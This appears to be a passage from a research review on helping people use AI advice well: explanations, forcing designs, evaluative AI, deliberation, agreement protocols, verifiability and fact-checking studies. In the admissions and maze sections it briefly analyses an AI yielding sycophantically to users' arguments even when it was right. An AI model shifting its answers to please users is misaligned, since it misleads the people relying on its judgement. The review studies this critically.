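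### When follow-up questions help

Conversation has clearer benefits when the goal is to understand an explanation. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) studied 120 people, mostly from outside computing, who saw explanations of how an AI had classified photographs. Some saw LIME explanations, and others saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that mattered most. Half the participants then discussed an example with a human expert they believed was a chatbot. The other half reread the material for 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations.

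In the test, participants had to choose the best of three models. All three gave the same answers on the pictures shown, so participants could identify the best one only from the explanations. For example, one model might have focused on a cat's head and body, and another on the background.

| Explanation | Correct choices before and after conversation | Correct choices before and after rereading |
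|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% |

People who had the conversation also rated their understanding more than a point higher on a seven-point scale, and their trust in the explanation method rose by about 0.8 points. Rereading had little effect on either. Many of their questions were basic ones about machine learning or how the explanation method works. A what-if tool can't answer those, and a designer might not think to cover them in a fixed text.

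Choosing a model is a real decision, and conversation made people better at it. But Zhang and colleagues picked images on which the better models had more sensible explanations, because they wanted to know whether people could use explanations that pointed to the better model. A loan officer can't count on sensible explanations being right, because the AI may give sensible reasons for refusing an applicant who would have repaid. The experiment did not measure whether people followed wrong predictions, and it can't show whether their extra trust would be justified when an explanation is misleading.

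*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to take over the human experts' role and tested it with 60 people in three equal groups. The study again measured comprehension, acceptance, trust and the ability to choose the best model. People who talked to the trained model improved more than those who talked to the same model without this training, and more than those who only read. To get enough training material, the researchers had the model write practice conversations and used a second program, which was right about 80% of the time, to remove false statements.

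### Correcting what people misread

A chatbot that answers every question may still leave a misunderstanding in place. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants read most of what was on the screen correctly, but ran into trouble when they wanted information the explanation didn't contain. One participant saw that three facts had counted against an applicant and concluded that their values needed to go up. But the weights in the explanation describe the current prediction and can't show what would happen if a value changed.

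Participants then saw a dashboard with three kinds of explanation, which together contained all the answers. Many kept relying on their favourite kind and either ignored the others or treated them as confirmation. An ordinary explainer chatbot, which answered each question with a suitable explanation, also often failed to correct participants' misunderstandings. It gave them the right information but didn't explain why their earlier interpretation was wrong.

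The Explanation Navigator adds that missing step by comparing each question with a list of what the current explanation can and can't establish. If the current explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says why and then offers a different explanation that does. For example, if an officer looking at SHAP weights asks how a larger income would affect the score, the chatbot would explain that the weights can't show this and then display a chart that does.

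Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator with 316 people. One group saw only an explanation, a second used a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, this time without a chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was that the explanation didn't give enough information to tell. The table shows how often people recognised this.

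| Explanation | Explanation only | Chatbot that states limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for each fact | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves showing the effect of changing one fact | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Users of the chatbots did better even on questions that the explanation could answer. For the weights, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4% with the full Navigator. The improvement therefore can't come only from users choosing "cannot tell" more often, though they may have done so after practising with chatbots that told them when an explanation couldn't answer their question.

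This is the most direct evidence that a chatbot can reduce false understanding. If the illusion of explanatory depth caused the over-reliance in the loan experiment, a chatbot like this should raise RSR. Xuan and colleagues did not measure decision accuracy or reliance on the AI, so this remains untested.

### Asking where the model goes wrong

None of the five explanations in the loan experiment showed people where the AI tends to fail. TalkToModel can do this when it has data with known outcomes. In one example, a user asks which patients over 30 the diabetes model usually gets wrong, and the reply includes a group of 53 patients for whom the model was wrong 62.3% of the time. A loan officer with similar information would know when to be suspicious. Slack and colleagues did not test whether such information improves decisions.

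Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* They asked 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data, which had learned implausible patterns such as higher demand in strong winds. Everyone saw charts of how each input affected the model's predictions. During 16 practice cases with feedback, half the participants could question a language-model assistant and the other half could consult written questions and answers. All participants then made predictions for new cases without assistance or feedback.

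Both groups predicted rentals more accurately than the model. The model's predictions were off by 120.6 rentals on average, compared with 100.7 for people who had used the assistant and 97.9 for people who had used the written answers. When asked to pick out where the model made large errors, the assistant group was right 34% of the time and the written-answer group 31%, compared with 17% for guessing. Neither difference between the groups was significant.

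Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change the result much, but the study was too small to be conclusive. The margin of error on the difference in prediction accuracy is about 13 rentals in either direction, more than half of the participants' advantage over the model. Participants also made only modest use of the assistance, so the comparison may not be very informative about people who question a model persistently.

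The experiment also does not show what gave participants their advantage over the model. They may have benefited from knowing from experience that few people cycle in a gale, or from feedback that showed them when the model was far off. Because no group worked without the model, the experiment cannot show whether participants achieved complementary performance. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study that varies the charts, the feedback and the type of assistance separately, and includes people who get no assistance.

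## Judging first, then discussing the disagreement

In the loan experiment, people answered before they saw the AI's prediction so that researchers could measure how the prediction changed their answers. Answering first may also improve the decision. A loan officer who sees "credit worthy" before opening the file may read it looking for reasons to approve. If the officer has already decided to refuse, perhaps because the applicant just lost a job, they can compare that reason with the AI's.

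### Which opinion comes first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever information comes first. *First Impressions* (2026) tested it with AI summaries and user reviews, which people read in either order before rating their attitude and their intention to buy. The ratings followed the AI summary more closely when people read it first. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second.

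*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar pull among pathology experts, who on average moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's. Their average weight of advice was 0.51, where 0 means keeping their own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not it was better than their own, and the pull seemed stronger under time pressure.

Answering first weakens this pull, but it can also lead people to underuse good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier comparisons of the two orders. People who see the AI's answer first decide faster and feel more confident, but they also follow more of its mistakes. Radiologists who answered first used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. One experiment found no difference in accuracy between the two orders. Answering first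 may therefore raise RSR and lower RAIR.

### Forcing people to think

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested having people answer before seeing the AI's prediction, as one of three "cognitive forcing functions". These interruptions push people to reason about a case instead of applying a quick rule such as "the AI is usually right". Clinicians have used them for years, for example in checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

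The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. They chose from about ten options at each step. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and gave reasons for its suggested replacements.

Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and reasons immediately, in some cases with a warning when its confidence was low. The three forcing designs delayed the suggestion in different ways:

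- **Update.** Participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **On demand.** Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Wait.** Participants waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
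| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but it did not make people more accurate overall. The figures imply that, for meals the AI got right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. Because the AI was right on 75% of meals, this small loss cancelled most of the larger gain on its mistakes. Every group was also less accurate than the AI alone. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the result as better decision quality but lower usability, though decision quality improved only on the meals the AI got wrong.

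The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no evidence that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second wait.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted the AI and liked the system slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The people who trusted and liked the system most did worst when the AI was wrong.

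Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with high and low need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient, by 21 points for the high group and 17 for the low group. Only the high group improved significantly on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. The researchers warn that such designs may mostly help people who already have an advantage.

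### Evidence without a recommendation

In all three forcing designs, the AI still recommended an answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes dropping the recommendation. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest.

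Most explainable AI resembles Bluster. If a doctor suspects influenza and the AI recommends a diagnosis of pneumonia, the AI explains why pneumonia is likely and perhaps why influenza is not. It doesn't help the doctor find the best case for influenza. Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI", in which the doctor chooses which diagnoses to examine and the system shows the evidence for and against each one.

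The argument is based on research into how experts decide. They tend to narrow the options by intuition, then look for evidence for and against each one. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing their attention on a single answer. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore.

Le and colleagues, who include Miller, built a version that calculates a "weight of evidence" for each fact:

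weight = log (probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

Suppose 60% of expensive houses are well built, compared with 20% of other houses. The ratio is 3, so good construction has a weight of about +1.1 for the hypothesis that a house is expensive. If 10% of expensive houses and 30% of the others are old, being old has a weight of about −1.1, so the two weights cancel out for an old, well-built house.

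In the experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for that answer. A second saw the same evidence with the answer hidden, and a third saw the evidence on all three prices but no recommendation.

| | AI's answer and evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence on all three prices |
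|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities people gave and what was true, so confidence improves the score only when people are right. The third group had the best score and took no longer than the others.

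Compared with people who saw a recommendation, this group's agreement with the AI was about 21 points lower when the AI was wrong and 7 points lower when it was right, so unlike the therapists who read counterfactuals, they did not just become more sceptical. As with the therapists, the benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong, and the losses would outweigh the gains if it were right more than about three quarters of the time. Le and colleagues had no unaided group, so they could not test for complementary performance.

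Evidence can mislead people even without a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price and everyone who saw it chose medium, but the true price was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI in a test with 375 people in Germany. Participants saw 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. People in the evaluative AI group could click one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against.

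| What participants saw | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| AI's probability only | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 |
| No AI | 0.200 |
| AI's probability and the evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence behind buttons (evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

The differences were not statistically significant, but the evaluative AI group had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 that people would get by always answering 50%. Only 57 of its 91 members opened the evidence in every round. When participants described how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one fact about the person, compared with 55% in the evaluative AI group. Kornowicz suggests that people may have left some of the thinking to the system.

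The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically and used six facts instead of 20. Their AI was also wrong more often, which favours any design that withholds the AI's answer. Neither experiment required people to commit to an answer before seeing the evidence, so neither fully tests an AI that responds to the user's own idea. The steered chatbot in the loan experiment came closer to this, and it did not significantly improve accuracy either.

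Both studies also used members of the public, while Miller had accountable experts in mind. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, and this tool would allow a more suitable test.

### Questions and objections

An AI can also prompt people to think by asking questions. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) turned explanations into questions. For example, the AI might ask whether a single case is enough to support a general conclusion, rather than point out that the statement generalizes from a single case. This leaves the reader to find the flaw.

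In an experiment at the MIT Media Lab, 210 people judged whether statements were logically valid. Those who saw questions recognised flawed statements better than those who saw ordinary explanations or got no feedback. They were also keener to check information against other sources. However, people who were simply more suspicious would also catch more flawed statements, so participants' accuracy on sound statements matters just as much. Skill at spotting bad logic may also not carry over to predictions about loans or defendants. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for designers, recommends the technique but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a system's users.

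A devil's advocate goes further by arguing against an answer whether or not it is wrong. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to argue against either another AI's recommendation or the majority opinion in a group. Objections to the AI's recommendation can reduce over-reliance on it, but they can also lead people to reject good advice. Objections to the majority opinion can expose errors that the group and the AI share.

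*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a devil's advocate combined with other help for group discussion. 138 groups of three chose the best candidate for a job. Each member had some information that the others lacked, so they had to share it to find the right answer. In some groups, a language model summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate. It had no access to the right answer. With its help, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

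The gain is large, and deference can't explain it, because the AI had no answer for people to follow. But the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the objections, since prompting quiet members would also bring out hidden information. It also doesn't measure complementary performance, because the AI made no prediction of its own.

An AI's objections may also make it easier for people to disagree with a group. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said of an AI devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another junior member doubted that the extra mental effort was worthwhile if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

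### Deliberating over an application

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, posted in 2024 and published at the CHI conference in 2025) describes a system in which people give a first answer and then discuss with the AI the specific points on which they disagree. The system helps people decide whether a university would admit an applicant to a graduate programme, using a profile of ten facts that include grades, test scores, country and the strength of the recommendation letters.

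1. The person rates how much each fact raises or lowers the applicant's chance of admission. The interface adds the ratings up into an overall prediction.
2. The AI's overall prediction and its ratings of the same facts appear beside the person's. These are SHAP weights converted into percentage points.
3. The system points out large differences and invites the person to defend their rating or question the AI's. A language model, GPT-3.5, conducts the conversation using figures from the prediction model and its training data, such as how the applicant's grades compare with those of other applicants.
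4. The person can revise their ratings at any time, and the AI's ratings change in response to the person's arguments. The person makes the final decision.

The AI's new rating is a weighted average of the two old ones:

new rating = [(1 − *U*) × AI's rating + *S* × person's rating] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

*U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both from 0 to 1. The language model scores *S* on nine criteria, such as relevance, logic and evidence.

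Suppose the AI rates an applicant's grades at +13 points and the person rates them at −5. The AI is fairly certain, with *U* = 0.2, and the person makes a modest argument, with *S* = 0.4. The AI's rating then has a weight of 0.8 and the person's a weight of 0.4:

(0.8 × 13 + 0.4 × −5) ÷ 1.2 = +7

The AI's rating falls by six points, and so does its estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. If the argument had scored 0.8, the two ratings would have had equal weight and the result would have been +4.

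The formula moves the AI towards the person whenever the argument scores above zero, even if the AI was right. This is milder than full sycophancy, because weak arguments have less effect. But *S* is a language model's rating of the argument, so a well-written mistake can move the AI further than a clumsy but correct objection. Some participants thought the AI gave way too easily, while others thought it compromised too little. Ma and colleagues ask who would be responsible if a discussion moved the AI from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

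### What the admissions experiment found

The experiment had 153 participants, all of whom had been admitted to an American graduate programme. The deliberation system was used by 48 of them, 51 used a standard explanation and 54 worked alone. The standard group also answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and SHAP weights, so answering first cannot explain any difference between the two AI groups.

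Each person judged four applicants. Ma and colleagues chose cases that were hard for both people and the AI, whose accuracy on them was about 50%.

| | Deliberation | Standard explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 68% | 71% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 47% | 65% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 23% | 51% |
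| Median weight of advice | 0.085 | 0.538 |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 4.5 | 5.5 |

People who deliberated were significantly more accurate than people given the standard explanation, and they over-relied on the AI less. They agreed with its correct predictions about as often. People in the standard group still moved about halfway towards the AI's prediction after answering first, with a weight of advice close to the pathology experts' 0.51.

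The deliberation group beat the AI but did not do significantly better than people working alone, so the experiment does not establish complementary performance. Beating the AI was the easier test, because Ma and colleagues had chosen cases on which it did no better than chance.

When the AI is at chance level, any design that makes people rely on it less also has an advantage. Suppose unaided people get 56% of such cases right, whether the AI is right or wrong. If they always follow the AI, their accuracy falls to 50%. If an interface hides the AI, their accuracy is 56%, and they give the same wrong answer as the AI in only 44% of the cases it gets wrong. Hiding the AI would then look better than the standard explanation on both accuracy and over-reliance, even though nobody had deliberated. The low weight of advice suggests that something like this happened, since people who deliberated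 mostly kept their own predictions.

The prediction model was right on 80% of its full set of test cases. If people agreed with its right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the experiment, the deliberation group would score about 65% and the standard group about 64%, both much worse than the AI. If the AI were right more than about 86% of the time, the standard group would score higher than the deliberation group. These estimates are rough, because people would probably behave differently on easier cases. Ma and colleagues also say that their results may not hold for a more accurate AI.

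The design also makes it hard to tell what helped. Besides having a discussion, the deliberation group saw figures from the training data that the standard group did not, and spent about seven times as long on each decision. A group that spent four minutes on each case without the AI would show how much of the gain came from extra thought. The results also depend on only four applicants.

The conversations give some evidence that questioning can reveal a model's faults. The model added 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for those from Asia, and 15 of the 48 participants noticed a bias. One participant asked why an applicant's country mattered at all. People expressed doubts or questions in 32% of conversations, accepted the AI's arguments in 17%, and reflected on or corrected their own views in 15%. The standard group could also see the weight for each applicant's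 country but could not ask about it.

Deliberation may be hard to sustain. Although 43 of the 48 participants said the discussion helped them make better-informed decisions, they were less satisfied than people working alone. In a pilot study with eight or ten applicants, the task took more than an hour. After three or four cases, people began moving the sliders without discussing the disagreements. A loan officer with a full day's applications would probably do the same, so the method seems best suited to a few difficult cases.

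### Newer designs

More recent studies have changed what the AI contributes after the person has started to think. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) proposes an AI that extends the user's own reasoning instead of presenting a separate opinion. Users would not have to make sense of a second view, but if their reasoning is mistaken, the AI might reinforce it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose between two statements, rated their confidence, read the debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, where a judge questions a single AI that defends an assigned answer,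 accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The contrast is partly due to the debate group starting below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more errors to correct. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people. If the groups were that size, the difference between their final scores could be due to chance. The experiment gives stronger evidence that a debate can correct people's first answers than that a debate works better than questioning one AI.

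The consultant defended the true statement in half the sessions and the false one in the other half, so questioning it was a harder test than questioning an AI that is usually right. The debate also had no AI recommendation whose accuracy could be measured separately, so its results can't show complementary performance. People were most accurate when several judges' answers were combined in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. As with the tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues tested, some of the benefit of a second opinion may come from adding another person.

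The most useful next experiment on deliberation would repeat the admissions study with an AI that is right about 80% of the time and give people working alone as much time as those who discuss their disagreements with the AI.

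## Exchanging evidence instead of verdicts

In the admissions experiment, the AI moved its rating towards the person's whenever the person argued well, even when its original rating was right. A better rule would have each side treat the other's estimate as a clue to what the other has seen. Theorists have worked out how much two parties could gain this way.

### Trading estimates until they match

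The theory starts with a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It concerns two people who start with the same beliefs, see different evidence, and update perfectly by the rules of probability. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two estimates must be equal. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 70% and an equally rational colleague puts it at 40%. The colleague has probably seen evidence against pneumonia, so the doctor should lower their estimate. If the doctor lowers it only slightly, the colleague learns that the doctor's evidence was strong and should raise their own estimate.

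Real doctors and models don't start with the same beliefs or update them perfectly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces those assumptions with a weaker one. In its procedure, the model gives an estimate, the doctor responds with another, the model revises its own, and they continue until the two estimates are close enough. Both then receive the true outcome before the next patient.

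The weaker assumption is "conversation calibration". Among all the cases in which the doctor estimates 60% just after the model has estimated 80%, about 60% of the patients must turn out to have the disease. The same must hold for every other pair of estimates and for the model's replies.

Ordinary calibration is easier to achieve than calibration in conversation. In the earlier set of 100 loans, the officer's 40% was calibrated over all the loans that received it, but borrowers repaid none of the ten among them that the AI had rated at 80%. An officer calibrated in conversation would reply 0% on those ten and 100% on the loans both had rated at 80%. After that one reply, the team would make 80 correct decisions, as many as the manager who had records of past disagreements.

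A little algebra shows why such conversations improve estimates. Let *y* be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. If the model says *v′* and the doctor replies *v*, calibration means that a share *v* of these patients have the disease, so

average of (*v′* − *y*)² − average of (*v* − *y*)² = (*v* − *v′*)²

Moving from 80% to 60% therefore cuts the average squared error by 0.04. Any reply that differs from the previous one by more than a margin ε cuts it by more than ε². The squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so long disagreements must be rare. Over enough cases, the two sides come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a share δ of cases. Where they need several rounds, their final estimates have a lower squared error than both the model's first estimate and the doctor's first reply.

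The limit doesn't depend on how much evidence each side holds, which is a strong theoretical result, but it is loose in practice. With a margin of ten percentage points and exceptions in 10% of cases, it allows 1,000 rounds per patient. Collina and colleagues also analyse a version in which the two sides exchange recommended actions, such as which test to order, and the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. Participants in the admissions pilot stopped discussing their disagreements after three or four applicants.

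The paper includes an algorithm that makes any model calibrated in conversation, whoever it talks to. But the paper only assumes that the person is calibrated, and the pathology experts don't seem to have been, since they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate whether or not it was better than theirs. People would also need to see many outcomes to learn calibration.

### Two bits

Two parties can also agree immediately and learn nothing. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Alice sees one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and Bob sees another. Each has to estimate the probability that the bits differ. Whichever bit one of them sees, the other's is equally likely to match or differ, so both say 50%. They agree, and both are perfectly calibrated. Further rounds wouldn't help, because each would have said 50% whichever bit they had seen.

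If Alice asks Bob what he saw, she knows the answer for certain. Similarly, suppose a payment is fraudulent exactly when the card and the shop come from different countries, and a bank clerk has one country and the AI has the other. The clerk could ask the AI for the other country and know for certain whether the payment was fraudulent.

The team does better than its members' individual accuracy would suggest. Alone, each member can only guess and is right half the time. If they guess independently, both are wrong in a quarter of cases, so under the earlier accuracy formula a team that chose between their guesses could score at most 75%. They score 100% by sharing what they saw.

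Collina and colleagues give a condition that rules such cases out. Whenever the combined evidence allows a better prediction than always giving the average outcome, at least one side's evidence must allow a slightly better one by itself. Simple additive problems meet this condition, unlike the two-bit example. If the officer knows an applicant's income, the AI knows the credit history, and each fact raises or lowers the chance of repayment by a fixed amount, then after enough rounds of trading estimates, the estimates are at least as accurate as those of the best additive model that uses both facts. Trading estimates is riskier when the meaning of one side's fact depends on a fact that only the other side has.

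Exchanging only verdicts loses even more information. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents take turns. Suppose they are deciding on a loan. The first agent's evidence raises the chance of repayment from 50% to 70%, the second agent's lowers it to 55%, and another fact held by the first agent lowers it to 45%. If the agents exchange percentages, they end up refusing the loan. If they exchange only verdicts, the first says "approve" at 70% and the second says the same at 55%. The first agent never learns that the second agent's evidence was unfavourable and can't tell whether its remaining fact raises or lowers the chance of repayment, so it says "approve" again. In this example, exchanging verdicts leads to the wrong choice in a quarter of cases.

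Shi and colleagues then tested language models that each saw part of a maze. Asking the models to state probabilities often worked no better than asking them to name their next move. Using past results to correct the stated probabilities consistently helped. In their theory, sycophancy is one source of distortion in these probabilities, because an agent that shifts its report towards the previous speaker's obscures its own information. The tests included no people, so they don't show whether a person and an AI would gain as much.

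### Explanations that let people check

If the AI can show people its evidence, they don't have to reconstruct it from a series of percentages. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer.

In the clearest example, an AI predicts that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. A person can check the path in seconds by tracing it with a finger, even though finding one may take a long search. If the path crosses a wall, the person rejects it and solves the maze unaided.

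Verifiable advice can help even if it is usually wrong. In another of their examples, someone who classifies 80% of images correctly works with an AI that is right on 10%. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and whether it is right is unrelated to whether the person would be, the team classifies 10% + 90% × 80% = 82% of images correctly.

A cited passage works like the drawn path. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted biography, the reader can confirm it at a glance. Highlighting is much less useful in a film review. An AI might call a review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlights show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the AI is right.

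A forecast that a defendant will reoffend is harder still because, as in the what-if experiments, nothing in the file can confirm it.

Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanations did not allow verification and the teams did not achieve complementary performance. In five, the explanations did allow it and the teams succeeded. The other three, including two from the 2021 experiments by Bansal and colleagues, were ambiguous because teams did as well without explanations.

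The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public. For example, they put the LSAT explanations in the unverifiable group, although a careful reader can check an argument about logic. In the later LSAT study, ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people catch some of its errors. In a stronger test, before anyone knew the results, independent judges would rate how easily people could check each explanation.

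Verification may also be able to confirm an answer but not refute it. A valid path proves that a maze has a solution, but an invalid path doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, an AI can reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who spots the bad reason may wrongly reject the answer.

Questions about alternatives can make an answer easier to check. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, in which the AI has to name the nearest. Drawing the path to that exit doesn't show that the others are further away. They predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. They did not test this, but the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues found something similar when people saw the evidence for all three price levels.

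### The cost of checking

People may not check an AI's answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of solving the problem themselves, checking the AI's answer or just accepting it. If checking takes about as much work as solving the problem, many will accept the answer. The researchers suggest this explains some of the disappointing results from earlier studies, in which reading an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

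They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI:

- On easy mazes, explanations did not reduce over-reliance. On harder ones they did, because checking a path saved more work.
- Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more.
- People over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.
- When the researchers measured how much money an explanation was worth to people, easy explanations and those for hard mazes were worth more.

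Over-reliance is therefore avoidable, at least in mazes. The results also suggest that questioning an AI is worthwhile when it makes checking easier, such as by bringing up the decisive line in a document, but a long conversation can take more effort than doing the task. In the loan experiment, the people who spent longest questioning a chatbot still had no way to check whether an applicant would repay.

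Mazes suit this theory well because the evidence needed to check the answer is on the screen, but for many important decisions that evidence doesn't exist yet. Fok and Weld recognise this, and add that two loan applications could be identical in every recorded detail and receive the same prediction, yet one borrower might repay while the other defaults. If reliance is judged by outcomes, an officer who follows the AI both times would show appropriate reliance once and over-reliance once, for the same behaviour. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the officer followed whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment, given what was known at the time.

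For such forecasts, a person can still check the facts behind the prediction, for example by phoning an employer to confirm that the applicant still has a job. Being able to verify a claim is very useful, but the agreement protocols can also improve decisions, and they need outcomes from past cases rather than proof about the present one.

### Evidence without a verdict

Fact-checking is a realistic task in which people can often verify the answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied it in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini models had given users. Skilled raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

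The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

The researchers first combined people and the AI without letting either see the other's answer. If the AI's confidence was above 62%, they used its verdict. Otherwise, they used the people's majority vote. People were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences left to them, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

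The next step was to help people with those 280 sentences. Ten groups of about 70 people saw different parts of the AI's work, and some groups never saw its verdict. The table shows how accurate people were when that verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
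| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | clearly worse |
| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | clearly worse |
| Two opposing AI arguments | no clear change | no clear change |

The full display helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. Search results and quotations were the only form of help that did. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may have found good evidence even when it drew the wrong conclusion, so a person who saw only the evidence could draw a better one.

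They then collected enough ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations to take majority votes. These are the results for all 1,918 sentences:

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One unaided person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of unaided people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people deciding its least confident cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence deciding those cases | 91.3% |

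The combined system was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, even though the AI was more accurate than the people. The AI decided about 85% of the cases by itself and several people voted on each of the rest, which differs from the usual AI-assisted decision. A single doctor or loan officer with the same evidence would probably gain less.

Practice may also explain part of the last two-point gain, because the people who saw the evidence rated sentences after the unaided group did, and some had done the task before. In an even later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and combining their votes with the AI gave 90.3%. The comparison between displays is more reliable because the researchers ran those groups at the same time.

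By that later round, the evidence no longer helped. The full display with verdicts and confidence made people significantly less accurate than they were unaided. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore need to change, or offer less help, as they improve.

### A broader test with a smaller gain

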